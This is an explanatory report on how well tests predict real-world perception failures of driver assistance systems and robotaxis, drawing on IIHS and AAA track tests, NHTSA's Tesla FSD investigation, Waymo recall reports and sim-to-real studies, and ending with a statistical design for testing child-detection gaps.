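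The night ratings can't explain all of the improvement that AAA measured. The Camry failed every night run in 2019 but was one of four vehicles rated superior in the first ratings, so Toyota had fixed most of the problem before any scores were published. The Malibu got no credit in 2022, and after three years of ratings the 2025 version still avoided the dummy in only one of five night runs. IIHS says carmakers are responding to its night test, but nobody has separated the test's effect from the effects of cheaper sensors, better software and planned regulation.

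The concern that carmakers tune their systems to standard dummies may apply here too. IIHS's dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS gave the CR-V its second-best night rating, "advanced", but in later tests the car did not slow for the dummy in black with low beams, or for reflective clothing under any lighting. Tuning could explain this, but so could the rating's use of high beams, since most advanced-rated cars in the first round performed poorly with low beams.

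The two best cars, the Forester and the Camry, show no sign of being tuned narrowly to the rating test. Both had superior ratings, though the Camry's was for an earlier model year. Both also stopped for outfits that are not in the test, the Forester in all but one run and the Camry in every run.

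## What do crash investigations and recalls show?

The track tests leave out fog and oncoming glare. Much of the public evidence on how production vehicles perform in these conditions comes from crashes. In the United States, the main public sources of this evidence are NHTSA's investigations and the recall reports that companies file with the agency.

### Which crashes companies must report

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed at the same time, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order doesn't cover emergency braking alone, so companies don't have to report a crash in which a human was driving and the car's emergency braking failed to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing.

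Companies have to report crashes involving driver assistance only if they are more serious, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Robotaxi operators must also report many minor crashes, so comparing the number of reports from Waymo and Tesla is misleading.

A crash report shows that a system was on shortly before the crash, but not whether the system caused it. The reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in which a Tesla system was reported as engaged, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records.

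### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating it after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could become the basis for seeking a recall, according to TTNews. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

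The investigation focuses on software that Tesla calls degradation detection, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla added it when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the title of two documents that closed the first stage of the investigation and opened the second, lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

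In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were, but its summary table lists the manufacturer as the source of information on two of the nine crashes.

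The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though perhaps only by warning the driver earlier. The analysis gives no reason to think the update would have helped in the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated software, and in March it did not know which cars had the update.

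Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had eliminated the effects of glare through "direct photon counting". This appears to mean that the software uses the image sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could help when processing discards faint detail, but not when fog or dust scatters the light before it reaches the lens.

### What NHTSA asked about radar

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, is for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wants these records because it considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented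 any of the nine crashes.

NHTSA also asked Tesla for any tests it ran in reduced visibility before or after it switched to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions. The results could be the best available evidence on radar's contribution, because they would compare one manufacturer's cars with and without it. They might not isolate radar's effect if Tesla changed the camera software at the same time.

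Several other requests cover information that outside researchers usually lack. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and then warn the driver. For two versions of the degradation software, it also asked for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and of training examples showing fog, glare or dust.

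The letter also requires Tesla to describe any changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether they led to more missed detections. Tesla must also explain why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking, which covered 695,000 Teslas, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Neither the letter nor the closure shows that Tesla reduced unnecessary braking at the expense of more missed detections.

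NHTSA suspects the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to step in. It cites 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether they match what the system can do. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Searches found no recall and no decision to close the investigation by early December.

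### What the nine crashes can establish

The crashes with an undetected vehicle ahead are some of the most direct evidence that a failure known from research also occurs in production cars. In these crashes, glare or dust impaired the car's cameras, and its software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Researchers had already shown that public camera detectors get worse in such conditions, as Xie and colleagues did with artificial fog. But NHTSA hasn't finished its analysis or published the camera images or detection scores that would show whether the production cars' detectors failed for the same reason.

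The missing warnings are a different failure. Studies of public detectors usually don't measure whether the software detects that its view is poor, or whether it warns the driver in time.

The investigation provides little evidence about failures to detect a person in a dark coat on an unlit road. NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the vehicle can't compensate for, and notes that headlights may compensate for ordinary darkness, as wipers may for rain.

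Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers used FSD for 10 million miles in fog, dust and glare, so the rate was 0.9 crashes per million miles. FSD would look safer than people driving the same cars without it if they crashed 1.5 times per million miles in those conditions, but three times as dangerous if they crashed 0.3 times. Cicchino could estimate the effect of pedestrian braking by comparing cars that had it with similar cars that didn't, but NHTSA's list has no comparison group.

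Calculating a crash rate requires the miles driven with FSD, because some owners of the 3.2 million vehicles may hardly use it. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD, but not for mileage by weather, so even a full answer couldn't be used to calculate the crash rate in fog.

The number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Even a complete crash count would leave out cases where FSD failed to detect a vehicle but the driver braked in time.

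### Did flashing lights hide emergency vehicles?

Researchers sometimes study a failure only after it has caused crashes. In 16 documented cases, Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) investigated whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights could have interfered with object detection.

Researchers bought emergency lights online and mounted them on ordinary cars. In one test, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 recorded a white Honda Civic for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The researchers ran four public object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 without the lights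 and 0.03 with them.

The evidence that the lights caused the swings is strong. In recordings from another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lights measured the same rhythm. The researchers also found the same kind of swings with six other driver assistance cameras and a phone.

The effect depended on the colour of the lights and the brightness of the surroundings. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames, and only a threshold above 0.9 could have excluded the car in those frames. With red and blue lights, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from a car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness, both above a threshold of 0.5.

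Feldman and colleagues report that three public trackers did not make up for the lost detections. Whether a tracker in a car would do so depends on how long each loss lasts. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle takes about 0.77 seconds, or 15 frames at 20 frames a second. A tracker with Apollo's settings would lose the car if the car went undetected for six frames of each cycle, while a tracker that tolerates 40 missed detections would keep it.

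The study shows that flare could plausibly have contributed to the 16 crashes, but not that it did. The flare appears in images from the Model 3's production camera. However, the detectors were trained on everyday photographs, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that Tesla's detector may behave differently. They also didn't test whether a Tesla would brake. If any of the crashed cars still had radar, flare can't be the whole explanation.

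The crashes have no comparison group either. Emergency vehicles often stop where drivers don't expect a parked vehicle, such as in a traffic lane, and a Tesla might have hit an unlit van there too. Feldman and colleagues also note that investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause.

NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. This supports the claim that the lights affect production cars, but it doesn't establish whether flare is the reason. Tesla replied only that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws.

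If flare is the cause, carmakers may be able to reduce the problem with software. Existing methods for removing flare made the images look better but didn't help the detectors much. Feldman and colleagues combined their own flare filter with a detector trained on night images with emergency lights added. On YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest by 0.33.

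### Robotaxi recalls

A robotaxi recall is often a software update, which the company may have installed before filing the report. Four of Waymo's recall reports describe a problem with perception or prediction.

| Report filed | What the robotaxis did | What failed, according to Waymo | Known collisions | Vehicles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | Prediction of the truck's movement | 2 | 444 |
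| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | Perception's damage score, and the map | 1 | 672 |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Detection or the response to it | 16 | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | A change to prediction led to a wrong decision | 0 | 3,067 |

In all four reports, Waymo left the field for the cause blank or marked it as not reported, so the only information about the causes comes from its descriptions of the defects.

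Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane hit the pickup at low relative speed, possibly because the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

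The second collision shows how failures can repeat across a fleet. Two robotaxis with the same software are much more likely than two human drivers to make the same mistake about a strange sight. None of the research discussed so far covers a vehicle towed this way, but the Uber crash had already shown that software can go wrong when it predicts that an object will move like others of its type.

In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it; the perception system gave it a low "damage score"; it was in the vehicle's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

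The damage score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause. If so, the software had detected the pole but didn't treat it as important. A study of miss rates would have counted the pole as detected, so ordinary detector research couldn't have revealed this failure.

NHTSA asked Waymo in May 2024 about seven collisions with gates and chains, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the objects or how it responded to them, without separating the two. Waymo says new software made such collisions much less likely, but doesn't claim that it ruled them out.

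Research had described the general problem that detectors learn a fixed list of object types and may miss things that aren't on it. The standard nuScenes detection task has ten types, including traffic cones and temporary barriers, but not gates or chains. A detector's score on that task therefore wouldn't have shown whether it could detect chains. A lidar can also miss a chain that hangs between two of its scan lines.

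**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified the robotaxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the robotaxi out of the way.

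Research on missed detections couldn't have predicted this behaviour, because the vehicles had responded to the bus. A test of the same robotaxis in July 2025 wouldn't have found it either, because it appeared only with the August release. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and had updated every vehicle by 17 November.

Incidents continued after the update. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while children were boarding. The result looked the same as in the earlier cases, but this time a human error contributed. Without a record of the worker's answer,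 an investigator might have blamed the prediction software again.

**Floods and construction zones.** Two recalls from 2026 are harder to classify. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its robotaxis might slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. The perception system had detected the danger, so better detection alone might not have fixed the problem.

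The other recall covers 3,871 robotaxis that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue* (Leggett, 2026) cites reports that the vehicles had failed to recognise such zones in Phoenix and San Francisco. The remedy also suggests a perception problem, since the new software detects when the vehicle is in a construction zone (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). The vehicle has to work out from the cones, signs and lane markings that the road is closed, and it could fail to do so even if its detector found every cone. A test that scores individual objects therefore doesn't measure this ability.

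### Can a low crash rate rule out a failure?

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This matches the 92% reduction reported in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, which also gives the company's figure of 80% fewer injury crashes overall.

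Such comparisons usually set a fleet's crashes per mile against an estimate for human drivers in similar places. They can show whether the fleet is safer overall, but an average can hide a specific weakness, such as detecting children less reliably than adults.

Robotaxis could have a serious problem with children and still have an excellent overall injury record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers injure 90 adults and 10 children over a certain distance, while robotaxis injure four adults and four children over the same distance. The robotaxis injure 92% fewer pedestrians overall, but the reduction is 96% for adults and only 60% for children.

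Rare situations affect the average even less. The two collisions with the towed pickup hardly changed Waymo's crash rate, although the software failed both times a Waymo vehicle encountered that truck. If robotaxis became common where trucks are often towed that way, the same fault would cause many more crashes.

A company can also lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult conditions. According to NHTSA (2026), after the flooding problem Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy. This is a sensible way to protect passengers, but if the robotaxis avoid flooded roads, their crash record can't show whether they now handle flooding safely.

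Past mileage may not apply to the current software either. The millions of miles that Waymo drove before August 2025 gave no information about a fault introduced in that month's release.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash rates. Good Morning America reported that the Austin school district had counted at least 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses by early December 2025, with no injuries. If each pass had a 15% chance of injuring a child, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in 19 passes. The real risk is probably far lower, but 19 cases without an injury are too few to show that.

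Tesla's figures are even harder to interpret. The company says that FSD is ten times safer than humans, and US senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Because a human supervises FSD, its crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. If FSD misses a car in the fog and the driver brakes in time, the failure doesn't appear in the crash statistics.

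A known failure also doesn't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Six vehicles passed the Austin school bus on 12 January, and only one was a Waymo.

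## How well do simulation and recorded data predict a real vehicle's failures?

Crash records only cover failures that have already happened on the road. To find failures sooner, developers run driving software on recorded sensor data or in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways the results can mislead them. The software may pass a simulated test that the real car would fail (false confidence), or fail a test that the real car would pass (a false alarm).

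### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, the software processes a fixed recording, and its decisions can't change what it receives next. Suppose the recording comes from a car whose human driver braked for a man in a dark coat. If the software decides not to brake, the next frame still shows the view from a car that is slowing down, so the mistake has no consequences.

Uber ran a replay test that fed recorded data from the Tempe crash to newer software. The test can show how early the newer version detected the woman, because the car would have been in the same place up to then. Once that version began to brake, the sensor data would no longer have matched the recording, so the replay alone can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

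In closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions move a simulated car, and the simulator generates new sensor data from the car's new position. Errors can therefore build up. A slightly wrong steering command moves the car off centre, which gives the camera an unfamiliar view and may lead to a bigger steering error.

Many tests fall between the two. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two versions of the NAVSIM benchmark. In the first, the software plans once from recorded images, and the simulated car follows that plan for a few seconds while the scene does not react. The second version adds artificial images that depend on the first plan. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), the software controls the car throughout, but other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a car behind may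 hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

Replay results don't always predict closed-loop results, even when both tests run on a computer. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on nuPlan, a public driving dataset. At intersections, replay and closed-loop measurements of how often the car came within one second of a collision had a correlation of only about 0.43.

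### Adding real hardware

Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds simulated input to a real driving computer. This can reveal delays, or errors from compressing a network to fit the car's chip, that don't appear on a powerful workstation. Because the input is simulated, the test may miss camera problems.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives around an empty area while its software receives simulated sensor data that match its position. In mixed-reality testing, the software receives the car's real sensor data with virtual objects added, such as a pedestrian pasted into the camera image.

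### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size Lincoln MKZ that ran Apollo and detected obstacles with lidar. They first simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which the car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. They called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of runs.

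They then recreated seven versions with a dummy on a test track that they had copied in detail for the simulator.

| Result in simulation | Versions tested | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but the sample was small. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Distances also differed a lot between simulation and track. In one version, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

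In one of the six unsafe track runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attribute the other five to prediction or planning failures, such as switching back and forth between yielding and going first. They report causes only for the track runs, so the unsafe behavior that recurred on the track may have had different causes in simulation.

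### Model cars

Most of the detailed comparisons use small model cars, which are cheap and safe to crash. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16 model that followed a lane around an 11-metre track at up to 5 km/h, with no traffic. It tested three steering networks, with one copy of each trained on simulated images and another on real ones. The simulated and physical cars therefore used the same network designs with different weights.

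The researchers disturbed the camera images in 19 ways, including noise, blur and artificial fog, at five strengths. They compared the outcomes in simulation and on the model car for 285 combinations of network and disturbance. The outcome was equally severe in 165 combinations (58%), worse on the car in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

A simulated pass was weak evidence of safety. In 25 (29%) of the 86 combinations in which the simulated car stayed on the track, the model car left it. The published totals imply that roughly nine in ten simulated failures also occurred on the model car. But the model car failed in 72% of all combinations, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance.

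The networks' own uncertainty helped identify the unreliable passes. Stocco and colleagues measured it by running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and seeing how much its steering varied. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes on the model car would still have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

Deliberate attacks on the images did more damage in simulation than on the model car. Attacks were less severe on the car in 16 of 36 combinations and more severe in none. One network failed under 8 of 12 attacks in simulation but under none on the car, perhaps because real images are noisier and harder to manipulate precisely. Published attacks tested only in a simulator may therefore look more dangerous than they are.

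The researchers added all these disturbances in software, even on the physical car, so the results don't cover real fog or printed patterns.

### Both kinds of error with the same software

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same software in simulation and on a similar model car. One system steered directly from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with a short-range depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

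| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality | Real car, real sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, ordinary simulation predicted failures that didn't occur in the physical tests, and in the other two it missed failures that did occur. Mixed reality matched the physical failure counts every time, though there were few runs. Neither system failed in any setup on an easier course, and the depth-sensor system didn't fail in the unfamiliar room.

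To find the cause of the failures in the second row, the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions instead of the system's detections. The real car then completed all eight runs, so perception errors must have contributed to the original failures.

### Why do the results differ?

One obvious reason is that the camera system was trained only on real images, so the simulated ones differed from its training data. For the depth-sensor system, the simulated data were too clean, so errors that occurred with the real sensor did not appear.

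The simulated car also moved differently from the physical model. It travelled 30% farther with the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius with the same steering commands. But the simulated path became much closer to the real one once the planner received the true obstacle positions, so perception mattered more than vehicle dynamics in this test. That may not hold for a full-size car braking hard on a wet road.

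Timing also affects how well simulation predicts a real run. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the same simulation five times, the car's path varied. The simulator itself was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They also list differences in computer hardware as a possible reason why track runs differed from simulated ones.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. Fremont and colleagues' dummy followed a set path whatever the car did, and the model cars faced only stationary obstacles or none, so these studies can't show whether simulated people react to a car as real people do. An unrealistic simulated pedestrian could turn a near miss into a collision by never stepping back, or hide a detector's failure by always stepping back.

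### Does neural rendering narrow the gap?

Neural rendering builds a model of a scene from images taken on a real drive, then uses the model to produce realistic views from nearby positions. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with real driving, using a full-size Volkswagen Passat, a research vehicle that steered from camera images. The real car completed all three runs along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at 20 km/h. In simulation, the same steering network failed all three runs with ordinary simulator images, after about a fifth of the route, but completed all three with images rendered by Gaussian splatting. Gaussian splatting also reduced a standard measure of the difference between the simulated and real images from 245.9 to 37.7.

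The better images from neural rendering removed a false alarm, but the real car never failed, so the test couldn't show whether they would reproduce real failures. The simulated car also took a somewhat different path from the real one, and 67% of its positions were outside the corridor used to judge the runs, by about half a metre on average. The scene had parked cars but no moving traffic.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, measured how closely a neural simulator's results track real ones. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations of the same drives, then added 781 drives that they only simulated. The simulated results can make an estimate of the real average more precise. Its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is

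*V* = (*σ*² / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² *k* / (*k* + *n*)),

where *n* is the number of paired drives, *k* the number of extra simulations, *σ*² the variance between real drives and *ρ* the correlation between real and simulated results.

The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. For distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the variance fell by 83%, so 138 real drives combined with simulation were as informative as 807 real drives alone. With a correlation of 0.43, as in the replay comparison, the variance would have fallen by only about 16%.

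This is strong evidence for those two averages, but weak evidence about missed pedestrians. The distance to other vehicles depends largely on their positions in the real drive, which the simulator copies, so that distance could match well even if the simulator reproduced no detector errors. Rare failures are also hard to compare. If a detector dangerously misses a man in a dark coat in one encounter out of 200, there is an even chance that 138 encounters include no such miss. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme results need separate tests.

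Close objects and unusual lighting remain difficult to simulate. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) found that two driving networks planned similar paths from real and rendered images in replay tests, but very close objects, the ones a car is about to hit, sometimes looked unrealistic when rendered. Developers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) named reflections and materials as remaining problems, and said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. At night, the headlights move with the car, so a different path changes the light on a pedestrian's coat, and a model built from one drive may not reproduce that change.

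### How do developers check their simulators?

The basic method is to run the same test in simulation and on a real vehicle and compare the results. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review, guidelines from the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations recommend that developers do this and justify any conclusions about conditions they didn't compare. Euro NCAP also checks virtual tests against physical ones, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have perfect perception, so passing doesn't show that the real car would detect a pedestrian in the dark.

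Some developers compare one simulator with another. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a simulator that generates new video with one that reconstructs recorded drives, and treats the reconstruction as a strong guide to real behaviour. It counts a collision only if the car is within 4 metres of its recorded path, where the reconstruction should be most accurate. This comparison wouldn't reveal errors that both simulators share, such as making a dark coat too easy to see.

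Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks, because 80% of the 235 studies in the review released no code, data or other test material. Jannussi and colleagues did publish their recording, steering network and test scripts. Researchers compared sensor data or detections in 107 studies, but safety outcomes such as collisions in only 34.

Openpilot is again the easiest commercial system to examine. *Lao Siji* ran its released network, with the weights unchanged, in closed-loop reconstructions of real scenes. The network takes no route as input, so it received each navigation command as a request to turn. This test shows how the network behaves in that simulator, but a car with openpilot may behave differently on the road.

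### Which questions can each method answer?

Replaying a recording from a car's own camera through the carmaker's detector can show that the detector finds a man in every frame. This rules out a missed detection only for that recording and that version of the software. If the man wears a different coat or the carmaker updates the software, the detector needs another test.

Closed-loop simulation is better for finding candidates for track tests. Fremont and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in only 2% of their simulated runs, so choosing track tests at random would probably have wasted most of a test day that took eight people to set up. Simulation can also isolate a cause. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulator benchmark, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic, so any difference in driving must come from the change to the route. Its developers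 don't argue that the results apply directly to real roads.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can show whether a delay seen on a workstation also occurs on the car's computer. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests can do the same for steering and braking, but they can't rule out a failure caused by the real camera, because the software never receives that camera's images.

Estimating a failure rate is the hardest task. The researchers chose how long the pedestrian waited and hesitated, so the 2% doesn't mean that one right turn in fifty is unsafe. Estimating a rate requires scenes that occur in the test as often as they do on the road, and enough real drives to correct the simulator's errors. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that basic questions remain open, including how to estimate the risk left after testing and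 when to stop. More simulated runs reduce random error but not the simulator's own errors, such as making the man's coat too bright in every run.

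## What evidence would settle whether a failure carries over?

Simulation can suggest which failures to look for in a production car. To confirm one, researchers have to reproduce it in the car, find out whether it has the same cause as in the laboratory, and check whether it leads to crashes. The detection gap between children and adults is a good candidate for this testing. All eight public detectors that Li and colleagues compared had the gap, but the existing track tests can't isolate it.

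### One design, step by step

Researchers should start by stating both the failure and its supposed cause. For example, they could claim that a car detects a child later than an adult because the child takes up fewer pixels, rather than just that cars are worse at detecting children. If the detector needs a certain number of pixels and the child is 63% as tall as the adult, as in the earlier camera example, it should first detect the child at 63% of the adult's detection distance, for example at 38 metres instead of 60.

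The cause could instead be a shortage of children in the training images. A third dummy, as short as the child but with an adult's proportions, could help to separate the two causes. The two short dummies would take up about the same number of pixels, but the car should do worse with the child if the shortage is the cause.

The researchers next choose vehicles by their sensors and software. They need several models that use only cameras, several that also have radar, and ideally some with lidar. They record each car's software version and block updates until the tests are over.

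The child and adult dummies should differ only in size. They cross on the same path at the same speed, in the same clothes and light, and neither comes out from behind parked cars. The researchers switch between them in random order, so that a drying road or a rising moon affects both equally.

The car's speed also matters, because a car that always stops for both dummies, or never stops for either, shows no gap even if its detector misses one more often. Testers can use a few trial runs to find a speed at which the car avoids the adult dummy about 90% of the time. The result then applies only to that speed and lighting.

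In each run, the researchers record when the car warns the driver, when it starts to brake and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. They can also film the dashboard, if it displays pedestrians, to see when the car detects the dummy. If the dashboard shows both dummies at the same distance but the car brakes later for the child, the problem probably lies in the planning or braking software.

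### How many runs does it take?

Suppose the car avoids the adult in 90% of runs and the child in 70%. The number of runs needed with each dummy is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two avoidance rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power.

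Detecting a gap between avoiding one dummy in 90% of runs and the child dummy in 70% would take about 60 runs per dummy, or 120 per car. If the car avoided the child dummy in 80% of runs instead of 70%, it would take about 200 runs per dummy. With five runs per dummy, the minimum in AAA's tests, a gap between 90% and 70% would be statistically significant about 2% of the time.

Measuring where the car starts to brake can reduce the number of runs needed. If it brakes 2 metres later for the child dummy on average, and the braking point typically varies by 3 metres from run to run, about 35 runs per dummy are enough.

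### Why more runs don't replace more models

Sixty runs per dummy show whether one model has a gap. They say little about other models, which have different cameras and software. If the aim is to estimate the average gap across many models, the typical error is

*SE* = √[(*τ*² + *σ*²/*m*) / *k*],

where *k* is the number of models, *m* the number of runs per dummy with each model, *τ* how much the true gap varies between models, and *σ*² the random variation between runs. The table assumes that the gap varies by 15 percentage points between models and takes *σ*² from the 90% and 70% above, which makes it 0.30.

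| Models | Runs per dummy with each model | Total runs per dummy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 17 points |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 15 points |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 9 points |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 5 points |

Testing one car ten times as often barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 60 runs over ten models halves it. But six runs per model are too few to judge any single model.

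The formula also assumes that the vehicle models are a random sample, but researchers usually test what they can rent. Several brands may buy the same camera system from one supplier, so testing ten of their models could provide little more evidence than testing one model ten times.

### What does a clean result rule out?

If a car never fails in *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as

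1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. With three runs, this is 63%, because a car that fails 63% of the time still gets through three runs without failing about 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The same limits apply to attacks. In the four-car sign test, most patterns failed in all three runs, but any one of them could still have a success rate as high as 63%. The Camry's five successful night runs in AAA's test don't rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. The true rates are probably much lower, but these tests alone can't show that.

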